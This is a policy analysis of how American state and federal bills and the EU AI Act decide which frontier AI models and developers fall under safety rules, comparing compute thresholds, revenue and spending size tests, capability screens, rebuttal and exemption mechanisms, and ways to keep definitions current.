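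The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed distillation more directly. It would have covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing. Because such a rule depends on where a model's abilities came from, it can cover a small model without lowering the compute threshold for everyone. But an authority would have to prove which outputs a developer had used, and the rule still wouldn't cover distillation below the cost cutoff.

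Further training can push an open-weight model past a compute threshold after its developer has published it. If one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another trains it with 2 × 10^25 more, the total exceeds 10^26, though the first company stayed below that threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggested minimal requirements for publishing the weights of models one or two orders of magnitude below a threshold. With a threshold of 10^26, these would start at 10^25 or 10^24.

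A company that trains one model above the compute threshold may have few duties for another model below it. SB 53 requires a report before release only for new or substantially modified frontier models, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). So Anthropic could be a frontier developer and still have no legal duty to publish a report on a highly capable Claude model trained with compute below the threshold.

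McCandlish also said that relying on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 had left the Hugging Face breach outside regulation. No one can confirm this unless OpenAI discloses the full training compute of the models involved, including the compute used for reinforcement learning.

The EU's threshold is more flexible because it creates only a presumption. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does. The Commission can also change the threshold. In California, lawmakers removed a proposed power for the Attorney General to adjust the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to the California Assembly's committee analysis. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page describes the remaining process, which is to collect public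 comments and send recommendations to the legislature, so changing the threshold requires a new law.

### The proposal to lower the American line

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish said that when the company supported SB 53, it had described 10^26 as a starting point. The lower threshold would cover the 400-billion-parameter model in the table and probably many of the Claude models that fall below the current threshold.

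Lowering the compute threshold might not work for long. If the compute needed to reach the same ability fell by two-thirds each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset about two years of progress. Lawmakers would then have to lower the threshold again or accept that it missed models they had meant to cover.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations is already too low. In an October post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that Anthropic's draft bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he also argued in November that compliance costs could give well-funded laboratories an advantage over smaller competitors. He put the leading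 models at around 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

Anthropic's figures make that comparison less convincing, since models can advance the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations. But Sacks is right that a fixed compute threshold covers smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. Training compute was a fairly good indicator of a developer's ability to pay when 10^26 operations cost $100 million. It is less reliable at 10^25 operations and with cheaper chips.

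California may also widen its rules. The November recommendations in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies. Applied literally, these standards would cover the small developers that a compute threshold exempts. By contrast, the revenue and spending limits in Anthropic's bill would let a startup train a model above 10^25 FLOP without the duties of a large laboratory.

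## Limiting duties to developers above a certain size

Under many American rules, a developer's duties depend on its size as well as on its model. California's SB 53 requires both startups and large companies to publish a report when they release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Only the large companies must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments.

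The main reason for a size test is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company needs similar lawyers, written procedures and outside auditors whether ten thousand or a hundred million people use its model. At the illustrative price of $1 million, one assessment would take 20% of a startup's revenue if it earns $5 million a year, but 0.2% for a company that earns $500 million. A university laboratory has no sales, so it would have to pay out of its research budget.

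A size test also lets lawmakers lower the compute threshold, as Anthropic proposes, without putting heavy duties on every startup that reaches it.

### The tests side by side

Most of the tests in the table come from laws and bills. The last is a sample clause from *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which proposes regulating companies instead of models. The clause has no compute threshold, while all the other tests apply only to developers of very large models.

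| Rule | Revenue | Spending | Needs | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act | Over $500 million from any source | No test | Revenue | Previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | Over $50 million from any source | At least $1 billion on AI development | Both | Previous 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | Over $5 billion from any source | At least $10 billion on AI development | Both | Previous 36 months |
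| Anthropic's framework of June 2026 | Over $500 million from AI | Over $1 billion on AI research | Either | One year |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | No test | Over $1 billion on general-purpose AI research | Spending | Previous calendar year, or planned for the current one |

Revenue is easier to check than spending on AI, because companies already keep accounts and rarely want to understate their sales to investors. Spending on AI takes more judgement to measure. The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives includes money for training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI. It also ignores the accounting practice of spreading a large purchase over several years, so a company that buys $1 billion of chips for training reaches the spending threshold at once. Money spent on safety tests also counts toward the threshold, though it is probably a small part of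 most budgets.

The measurement period affects how soon a growing company is covered. A developer whose revenue rises from $40 million one year to $900 million the next counts as large in California only from the following January. The FRONTIER Act would recalculate on the first day of every month. A laboratory that began spending $50 million a month would reach $1 billion after 20 months.

A revenue test doesn't necessarily protect universities. California's $500 million threshold is not limited to income from AI, and a big private university can take in well over that each year from tuition, grants and hospitals. Few universities can currently afford a training run of 10^26 operations, but New York's explicit exemption for academic research is safer for them than a revenue limit.

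### What changes between "and" and "or"

Revenue shows roughly what a company can afford, while spending on AI is better evidence of how capable its models may be. A rule that applies only to developers above both a revenue threshold and an AI spending threshold covers fewer developers than one that applies to those above either. Suppose four developers have each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and each developer's annual revenue and AI spending have stayed the same for three years.

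| Developer | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI spending | Large in California? | Large under the FRONTIER Act? | Large under Anthropic's framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research laboratory | $3 million, all from AI | $2 billion | No | No | Yes |
| Bank | $40 billion, none from AI | $200 million | Yes | No | No |
| Startup | $100 million, all from AI | $400 million | No | Yes | No |
| Software company | $700 million, all from AI | $250 million | Yes | No | Yes |

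No developer in the table is large under all three tests. The laboratory has spent $6 billion in 36 months, six times what the FRONTIER Act requires, but its revenue is only $9 million, below the $50 million threshold. Its lack of sales is a poor reason to exempt it, because a laboratory that spends $2 billion a year can afford an assessment. It may also have a very capable model that it uses only internally.

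Replacing "and" with "or" in the FRONTIER Act would cover the laboratory, but the other three developers would then count as large too. Any company that had trained a frontier model and earned about $17 million a year would meet the revenue test. An "or" rule therefore needs a much higher revenue figure, such as the $500 million in Anthropic's framework.

The FRONTIER Act's definitions do not specify whether "gross revenues" include interest, so the laboratory's status could depend on how much interest it earns. If it keeps $1 billion in reserve at 4%, it earns $40 million a year, or $120 million over 36 months. Counting that interest would make it a large developer even if it gained no new customers.

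The AI Kill Switch Act would apply its thresholds to each system separately. According to Broadband Breakfast, a system would be covered only if the computing used to train it cost over $100 million at US cloud prices and its operator earned $500 million from it in the previous year. A company with five systems that each earn $300 million would have no covered system, despite $1.5 billion in total sales.

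### How New York adopted California's test

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 measured a developer's size by its spending on computing. It covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million, with a separate rule for distilled models. It applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training such models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments of March 2026 removed the minimum training cost and the rule for distilled models, and set $500 million in revenue as the threshold for a large developer.

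Removing the cost floor extended the act to more models. If computing cost half as much as in 2023, a developer could train a model with almost 2 × 10^26 operations before reaching the floor, so the old version would have covered fewer models of a given size as chips improved.

The other changes narrowed the act. The research laboratory in the table would have been a large developer under the 2025 version because of its spending on computing, but it is not one under the revenue test. A small model distilled from a frontier model is now outside the act unless its own training uses more than 10^26 operations.

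A developer can use much the same documents in New York and California. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His argument is weaker for these laws because they exempt small businesses from the strictest duties. It applies better to a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue.

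Utah's legislature considered a similar bill, with the same compute threshold and the heaviest duties for developers that earn at least $500 million a year. Despite these limits, the White House told a state senator that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Utah Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### The federal tiers

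The federal size test changed within seven weeks in 2026. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It defined large developers as those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year (Roll Call, 2026). Its main duties also largely matched those in state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

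The 269-page draft also covered research funding, teacher training and other subjects. Up to eight House committees would have had to consider it as a single bill, so the sponsors split it up (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July and which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

Much of the public argument in between was about preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, opposed the draft for a similar reason. It endorsed the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors limited preemption to the catastrophic-risk issues the bill regulates,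 according to Capitol Releases.

The new size test also changed which developers would have the heavier duties. Of the four developers in the table, the bank and the software company were large under the June draft, but only the startup is large under the July bill. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) describes the higher tiers as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures". That may explain why the revenue figure fell to $50 million over three years, an amount that most companies spending $1 billion on AI would exceed.

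The two tiers add duties gradually as a developer grows. All frontier developers must publish a report on release, large ones must also pay for a yearly audit, and very large ones must let a licensed outside organisation assess them continuously. With a single limit, a company would take on every duty at once when its revenue passed that limit.

The bill lets a Commerce Department official raise the limits on revenue, spending and compute, but not lower them. The official must review the limits at least every two years, consider improvements in the efficiency of algorithms and chips, and aim to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. But greater efficiency can be a reason to lower a limit. If better methods let a laboratory build an equally dangerous model for $300 million, a $1 billion limit would not cover that laboratory, and only Congress could lower the limit.

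Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November 2026. The revision would let states keep laws that protect the public more than the federal one does. Lau and colleagues report that it would also expand incident reporting, and that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Neither their account nor Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) mentions any change to the size tiers. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, so the July figures remain the latest published. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

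### The case for regulating companies

These laws cover developers based on the models they develop, and use company size only as an additional criterion. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should mainly target the company instead. They would apply it to any developer whose spending on advanced AI passes a threshold, and have it cover everything the developer does that creates serious risk.

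One argument for basing the threshold on a developer's yearly research budget instead of training compute is that compute is becoming harder to define. If a training run fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy, legislators have to decide whether the lost work counts. Once models keep learning while customers use them, the line between training and use also becomes unclear. States could answer these questions differently, and a developer could arrange its training to stay just under the threshold. Research budgets are easier for legislators to follow, and the group of leading companies changes more slowly than their technology.

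Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This strengthens the argument for basing the threshold on a company's spending rather than on training compute, because a spending threshold would cover Anthropic whatever training methods it used.

Some dangers also have little to do with any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that fails to guard a powerful new training method, which a foreign government steals and uses to build its own models. Another developer might have a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has it. Each might pose little danger alone, but someone who combined them could do serious harm. Rules that only require assessments of individual models could miss these dangers.

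One argument for supervising AI developers, rather than only approving their products, is that they resemble banks. An AI service's safety depends on filters, monitoring and security that the developer must keep working every day. Similarly, a bank's failures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. Regulators can approve medicines individually because a manufacturer's actions usually don't make a medicine riskier after it leaves the factory.

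Regulating the company also avoids disputes over which changes to a model require a new report. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it has found in its models, with an extra report before any decision that could greatly increase the risk.

Their sample clause still has to define general-purpose AI to separate the relevant research from other spending. It covers work intended to produce models that can do "a wide range of intellectual tasks" and reason about as well as a typical person. A company could dispute whether a project had that aim, much as it could under the state definitions of a foundation model. But this would matter only to companies with around $1 billion at stake, and they can afford lawyers.

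Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could combine the two approaches by applying to any company that has trained one model above 10^26 operations and then regulating all of that company's risky activities. California's law partly does this, since a large developer's framework must cover its internal governance, but the risks it addresses are still those of frontier models.

### A small firm with a dangerous model

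Suppose a 30-person firm spends $20 million training a model, partly on the outputs of a larger one, and the new model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon. Every size test in the table would exempt the firm from the stricter duties. Under most American rules, the compute threshold would probably exempt the firm anyway, so the size test matters only if the model is above that threshold.

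Ball and Ramakrishnan say that rules for large companies may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. A separate regime might work if only a few smaller firms could build such models. They think strict controls on who may own or use a model would threaten personal liberty, so they put more weight on protecting critical infrastructure against attack.

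They still think that rules for the largest developers would be necessary, because some dangers will appear in those developers' models first. If a large company finds that its model can help with a biological weapon, and reports it, governments and other developers have some time to prepare before smaller firms' models can do the same. That argument depends on the delay being long enough to use, and on smaller firms developing the capability later than large ones. A small firm that specialises in biology might develop it first.

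One alternative is to drop the size limit for some duties. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports audits for all frontier developers, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Such audits would cover the research laboratory in the table, but would cover the firm of 30 people only if its model passed the compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act would already let the Commerce Secretary suspend a frontier model from a developer of any size on finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

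### Models from abroad

A foreign developer covered by a size test may still escape it in practice. The FRONTIER Act applies to entities operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", which could include a Chinese laboratory whose model Americans download. But a laboratory that gives its model away may earn little from it, and an American authority would struggle to obtain the accounts of a private Chinese company. Fines would also be hard to collect if the laboratory had no property in the United States.

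The law is easier to enforce against American companies that build on the model than against its Chinese developer. The bill counts the original training run together with any fine-tuning, so a startup that fine-tunes a Chinese model trained with more than 10^26 operations could arguably become a frontier developer. As a small developer, it would have the lightest duties. It would have to publish a report on release but would not need a safety framework or an audit. It would also know less about the model than the Chinese company that trained it.

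Removing the size limit would do little about this, since it would not give American authorities more power in China. But it would put heavier duties on the startup, which might have no way to learn what data the original developer used to train the model.

### Companies that split themselves up

A developer that spends $1.2 billion a year could try to avoid a $1 billion limit by dividing the work among three companies that spend $400 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such schemes. Banking regulators look for common control, and labour law can treat several firms as one employer if they operate as a single business. Few companies build frontier models, so an attempt to hide such a company would probably be obvious.

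California and the federal FRONTIER Act count a developer together with its affiliates, meaning companies under the same control. California's definition includes direct and indirect control, but the federal bill mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, the bill would count a company that the developer owns through a holding company but not one that it owns directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, but directly owned subsidiaries could use it to argue that each should be assessed separately.

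Genuine partnerships are harder to deal with. Suppose a cloud company owns 30% of a laboratory and sells it computing worth $900 million for $200 million. If the cloud company does not control the laboratory, the two are not affiliates. The spending test might then count only the $200 million that the laboratory paid, although its model benefited from far more. A limit based on the market value of computing, like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, would avoid this problem.

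### Whether large developers wrote the limits for themselves

The companies these rules cover have helped shape them. Anthropic supported SB 53, published its own framework and circulated a draft federal bill. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, co-wrote a paper in September that warned of industry capture and "regulatory moats" (rules that protect established companies from competitors). It also noted that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may miss civil rights harms.

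When David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture in October 2025, Dario Amodei replied that SB 53 spares the company's smaller competitors by exempting those with less than $500 million in revenue from its main requirements. He added that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors defend its tiers on similar grounds. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

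A size threshold works well for small startups but less well for a company about to become large. The leading developers already have safety teams and published frameworks, so requiring them adds little to their costs. Under the FRONTIER Act, after the law's first year, a fast-growing rival would have to set up a safety team and publish a framework within 90 days of becoming large. The leading developers could also gain if a federal law they found acceptable preempted stricter state laws.

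Anthropic's "or" test, which a developer can meet through spending alone, is mixed evidence about the company's motives. The test would cover Anthropic itself. It would also cover a rival laboratory that spends heavily but sells nothing, which the revenue tests in California and New York leave out. Including such a laboratory would burden a competitor, but it would also close one of the most serious gaps in the existing laws.

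## Using capability tests and exemptions to narrow coverage

If a law covered only dangerous models, someone would have to assess every model to find out which ones it covered. The usual solution is to screen models with a cheap filter and then test those that remain.

In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) recommended to a group advising California that models be filtered by training compute first and then tested for capabilities, because capabilities are a better guide to risk than compute.

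| Stage | What it needs | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Compute filter | The planned model size and amount of training data | No duty to assess, or go on to light testing |
| Light testing | A model to test and a set of automated tests | A short justification for doing less, or a full assessment |
| Full assessment | Expert testers, several weeks and a version of the model with few safeguards | Release, release with more safeguards, or no release |

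Suppose that 200 models exceed a compute threshold, light testing costs $20,000 per model (another invented figure), and 30 models then need a full assessment at $1 million each. Developers would spend $4 million on light tests and $30 million on full assessments, compared with $200 million if they fully assessed every model. However, the light tests may be the only evidence that the other 170 models are harmless.

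### The EU's presumption and how to rebut it

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to meet this test. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider notifying the Commission that its model has reached or will reach this threshold can contest the presumption by submitting "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model is an exception.

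If the European Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the provider's systemic-risk duties end when the Commission notifies it of the decision. If the arguments are rejected, the Commission explains, the duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold. A provider therefore can't safely delay its risk assessment while it waits for an answer.

The timing also makes a rebuttal harder to support. Companies plan their computing in advance, as the Act's preamble notes (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*), so the notice can fall due before the model exists. The provider then has to argue from forecasts or from tests of earlier models.

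As the most advanced models improve, a provider can more easily show that its own model is less capable than they are. A provider whose new model only matches the leading models of two years ago has a good argument that the model lacks the most advanced capabilities, even if those older models could already help with a cyberattack.

The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice wanted the Commission to make rebuttal quick and reliable. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. Kumar and Manning's forecast of model numbers for 2028 suggests there could be many more providers, although one provider may have several models. The experts also suggested changing the threshold or adding capability criteria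 to it.

The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, part of a series that the European Commission (2025) announced, proposes measuring capability by combining scores from several general tests into one number. A statistical method would set each test's weight based on how scores on the different tests vary together. The enforcement authority would choose a reference model to set the threshold, and any model that scored above that threshold would count as having high-impact capabilities.

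Suppose the weights are 0.3 for each of two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 0.2 each for tests of mathematics and programming. A model that scores 70, 50, 80 and 85 gets a total of 69:

0.3 × 70 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.2 × 85 = 69

If the threshold is 75, a provider whose model scores 69 has a measurable basis for its rebuttal. But the score is an average, so a model that is mediocre at most subjects and excellent at breaking into computers might also score 69. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks in General-Purpose AI Models*, another study in the series, proposes adding tests for particular dangers, though it describes those tests as still in development.

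### Designating models below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists some of the criteria, including the model's size, the quality of its training data, its test results and its number of users. The Commission could use this power to cover a small model trained on a larger one's outputs.

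Such models are hard to find because their developers have no duty to notify the Commission. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants and high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the 60-member panel had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began in August, and that the Commission had opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Those channels may reveal a dangerous model, but probably only after its release.

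As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any decision on a rebuttal or any designation of a model below the threshold. Providers therefore have no public precedent for how much evidence a successful rebuttal needs.

### Models similar to one already assessed

A successful rebuttal removes all the systemic-risk duties. A provider that accepts those duties can get more limited relief under the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for showing compliance with the Act. The provider can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an already assessed model, which the Code calls a safe reference model.

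The provider makes the comparison separately for each risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. To serve as the reference, a model must meet three conditions:

- It went on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared in July 2025, or it has completed the Code's full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report.
- The provider knows enough about its design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards.
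- There is no other good reason to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model has conditions of its own:

- The provider doesn't foresee any materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on light tests of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk. The provider may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
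- No known difference in its abilities, behaviour or safeguards could reasonably lead to a material increase in risk.

A provider that meets these conditions does not need to have outside evaluators test the model for that risk or give independent evaluators free access to it for that purpose after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the provider can also skip the usual six-monthly updates to its report. It also does not have to publish a summary of the report, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It still has to identify the risks, run the light tests and explain to the AI Office why the model qualifies.

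*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models to explain the rule. If Anthropic trains all three at once, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it should have little extra work to do for those two.

The details matter, however. Suppose a developer fully assesses a large model, trains a smaller sibling on its outputs and gets these scores out of 100:

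| Light test | Large model | Small sibling |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 82 | 71 |
| Biology laboratory problems | 64 | 52 |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 47 | 58 |

The sibling model scores lower on both tests relevant to biological weapons, so it qualifies for that risk if it has the same safeguards and there is no other cause for concern. It does not qualify for cyberattacks, because extra training on programming has raised its score by 11 points. The developer therefore needs outside evaluators for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

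Now suppose the developer offers the large model only through an API with filters but wants to publish the sibling's weights, which would let people use the sibling without those filters. The sibling would probably no longer qualify for the exemption, even for biological weapons, although its test scores have not changed.

Minor increases allowed under the exemption could add up if developers compared each new model with the previous one. If each model scored one point higher than the last, the tenth would score ten points above the only model that had been fully assessed. The Code appears to prevent this, because a new reference model must have completed the full assessment, so a model that skipped parts of it cannot serve as one.

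A company can use a model released before the Code as a reference model without a full assessment under the Code, provided that it knows enough about the model and has no good reason to think it unsafe. This remains a weakness, because the comparison may show only that the new model is no worse than one that nobody examined closely.

The rule also helps established developers most. A startup can't compare its first large model with a rival's closed one, because it lacks the necessary information. It could use an open-weight model as its reference only if it had enough information about that model, which the weights alone may not provide.

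The Code also exempts providers from its security commitments for any model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one anyone can download. As open-weight models improve, this exemption will cover more closed models.

Developers have also sought to count only the risk a model adds beyond that of other available models. The AI Office lets them use such "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict proof, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026).

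### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Training compute, tested capability and estimated risk suit different decisions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a capability threshold as an ability that requires extra safeguards, and a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm.

| Threshold | When the developer can apply it | Decision it can support | Main weakness |
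|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Before training | Whether to examine a model more closely and take early precautions | Only loosely related to danger |
| Capability | Once there is a model to test | Whether to add safeguards or pause before going further | Leaves out who will use the model and how well society can defend itself |
| Risk | After estimating how likely and how severe the harm is | In principle, whether to go ahead; for now, where to set capability thresholds | Estimates are unreliable |

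Other industries already use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator considers a plant's yearly risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

A similar calculation for AI shows why nobody can yet rely on one. Suppose that 20 groups a year would use a model to try to shut down a power grid, and that the model raises each group's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000:

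20 × (0.0001 − 0.00001) = 0.0018 extra attacks a year

If 20 groups would try and the limit is 0.001, the developer must reduce the risk before release. Filters that stopped 90% of the groups would lower the estimated risk from 0.0018 to 0.00018. But if only five groups would try, the estimated risk is 0.00045 and the model passes without filters. Nobody knows whether the right number is five or 20, and a developer that wants to release the model has a reason to choose five.

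Koessler and colleagues still see a use for these estimates. A company that fixes the acceptable risk in advance will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever it found is acceptable. A common unit, such as expected deaths, also lets it compare a cyber risk with a biological one. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk society should accept.

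The FRONTIER Act would leave much of that choice to developers and licensed outside organisations. Large developers would choose their own "risk thresholds" (capability thresholds, in the terms above) for judging whether a model has a dangerous capability. For very large developers, licensed outside organisations would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, they would have to consider the probability and magnitude of both, but the text gives no figure, so two organisations could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

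*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes a related problem in Europe, where companies' own criteria still partly determine what "frontier" and "safe" mean. It proposes a public classification of such choices, so that the AI Office could compare them without telling companies which to make.

### Keeping a definition current

Technical thresholds can become outdated. In the 1990s, the US restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many million operations a machine could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon became that fast, so the Clinton administration had to raise the limit repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best", according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*.

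The most direct solution is to let a regulator change the definition. The EU Act requires the Commission to adjust the compute threshold when necessary. A US agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and respond to them, which can take several months to several years. White House review of major rules usually adds several more months. An agency can skip some of these steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in 2023 for a rule on chip exports to China.

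American courts may also reject an agency's definition. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that "small electric motors" included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The court upheld the rule because the statute was unclear and the agency's reading was reasonable. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, courts no longer have to accept a reasonable reading and can choose the one they find more faithful to the statute. Congress can largely avoid this problem by expressly giving an agency the power to define "frontier model". But if it authorises the agency to change only the compute threshold, the agency may be unable to switch to another measure when compute is no longer a useful one.

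A purpose clause limits how a regulator may use such a power. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that a law could let updates cover only models that are the most advanced so far in some field or that substantially increase a named risk. Or it could require the regulator to exclude models that it "confidently believes pose little or no material risk". Companies would then have less reason to fear that a law about catastrophes would gradually extend to ordinary chatbots.

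Some definitions adjust without a regulator's decision. The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10^26-operation model did in 2024. Because this second clause kept the level of ability constant, it would have covered smaller training runs as training methods improved. Developers would have had to work out for themselves how much compute that meant each year. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the clause with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million.

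A definition could also depend on how well regulators understand a model. US law treats a chemical as "new" if it isn't on the Environmental Protection Agency's list of substances already made in the country. A similar list for AI would release developers from the heaviest duties once officials understood a type of model. This would focus those duties on models whose dangers are unfamiliar. But familiarity alone is a poor reason to exempt a model, because a well-understood model can still be dangerous.

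Arnold and Bernardo suggest exemptions that take effect after release. For example, a model might lose some of its duties if it has contributed nothing to a given risk after months of use, or if few people still use it. The law would have to specify who decides, on what evidence and for how long. Such an exemption could spare developers years of updating risk assessments for old models, but it would not reduce the cost of the assessment before release.

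### A threshold that can only rise

Under the FRONTIER Act's purpose clause, each threshold should cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. But the Commerce Department official who sets the thresholds could only raise them, and an increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

The effect of this limit depends on how fast training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 9 × 10^26 operations to reach in 2026, and this number falls by two-thirds each year.

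| Year | Operations needed | Above the 10^26 threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 9 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 2027 | 3 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 2028 | 1 × 10^26 | No, because the bill covers only models above the threshold |
| 2029 | 3.3 × 10^25 | No |

From 2028, a developer could build a model with this ability without having any duties under the bill. The official might notice this in one of the reviews required every two years, but could only announce that an increase was not warranted.

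Cheaper chips would meanwhile let more companies train harmless models above 10^26. The official could exempt many of these models by raising the threshold to 3 × 10^26, but then developers could reach the dangerous ability without duties in 2027, a year earlier. The official could not reverse the increase if it turned out to be a mistake, so a cautious official might never raise the threshold, and the harmless models would stay covered.

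The power is probably one-way because of fear that an agency would gradually expand its own authority. A lower limit would also address that fear. For instance, Congress could let the official reduce the compute threshold to 10^25 but no further, and require evidence that models below the current threshold present catastrophic risk.

### Defining frontier models by what they can do

Maldonado's 2026 proposal would replace compute-based definitions with a federal one based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. Congress would direct CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to consult companies, write the definition and update it regularly.

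The 2023 executive order is a partial precedent. Its main definition covered large general-purpose models that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. The 10^26 threshold was a placeholder until the Commerce Department wrote more detailed technical conditions.

A capability-based definition could cover an efficient small model and exempt a large harmless one. It would also remain accurate as training methods improved. But a developer might spend $50 million on training and only then learn that it needed outside evaluators and a safety framework. The definition also couldn't easily support duties that apply during training, such as protecting the weights from theft. A law could reduce both problems by basing the early duties on planned compute and the later ones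 on capability.

The tests also become obsolete. Once most new models score near the maximum on a test, it can no longer distinguish the strongest from the rest. New tests take time to develop, and when they replace the old ones, the next version of an exempt model may be covered even though its abilities have barely changed. A fixed timetable for replacing tests would at least make such changes predictable.

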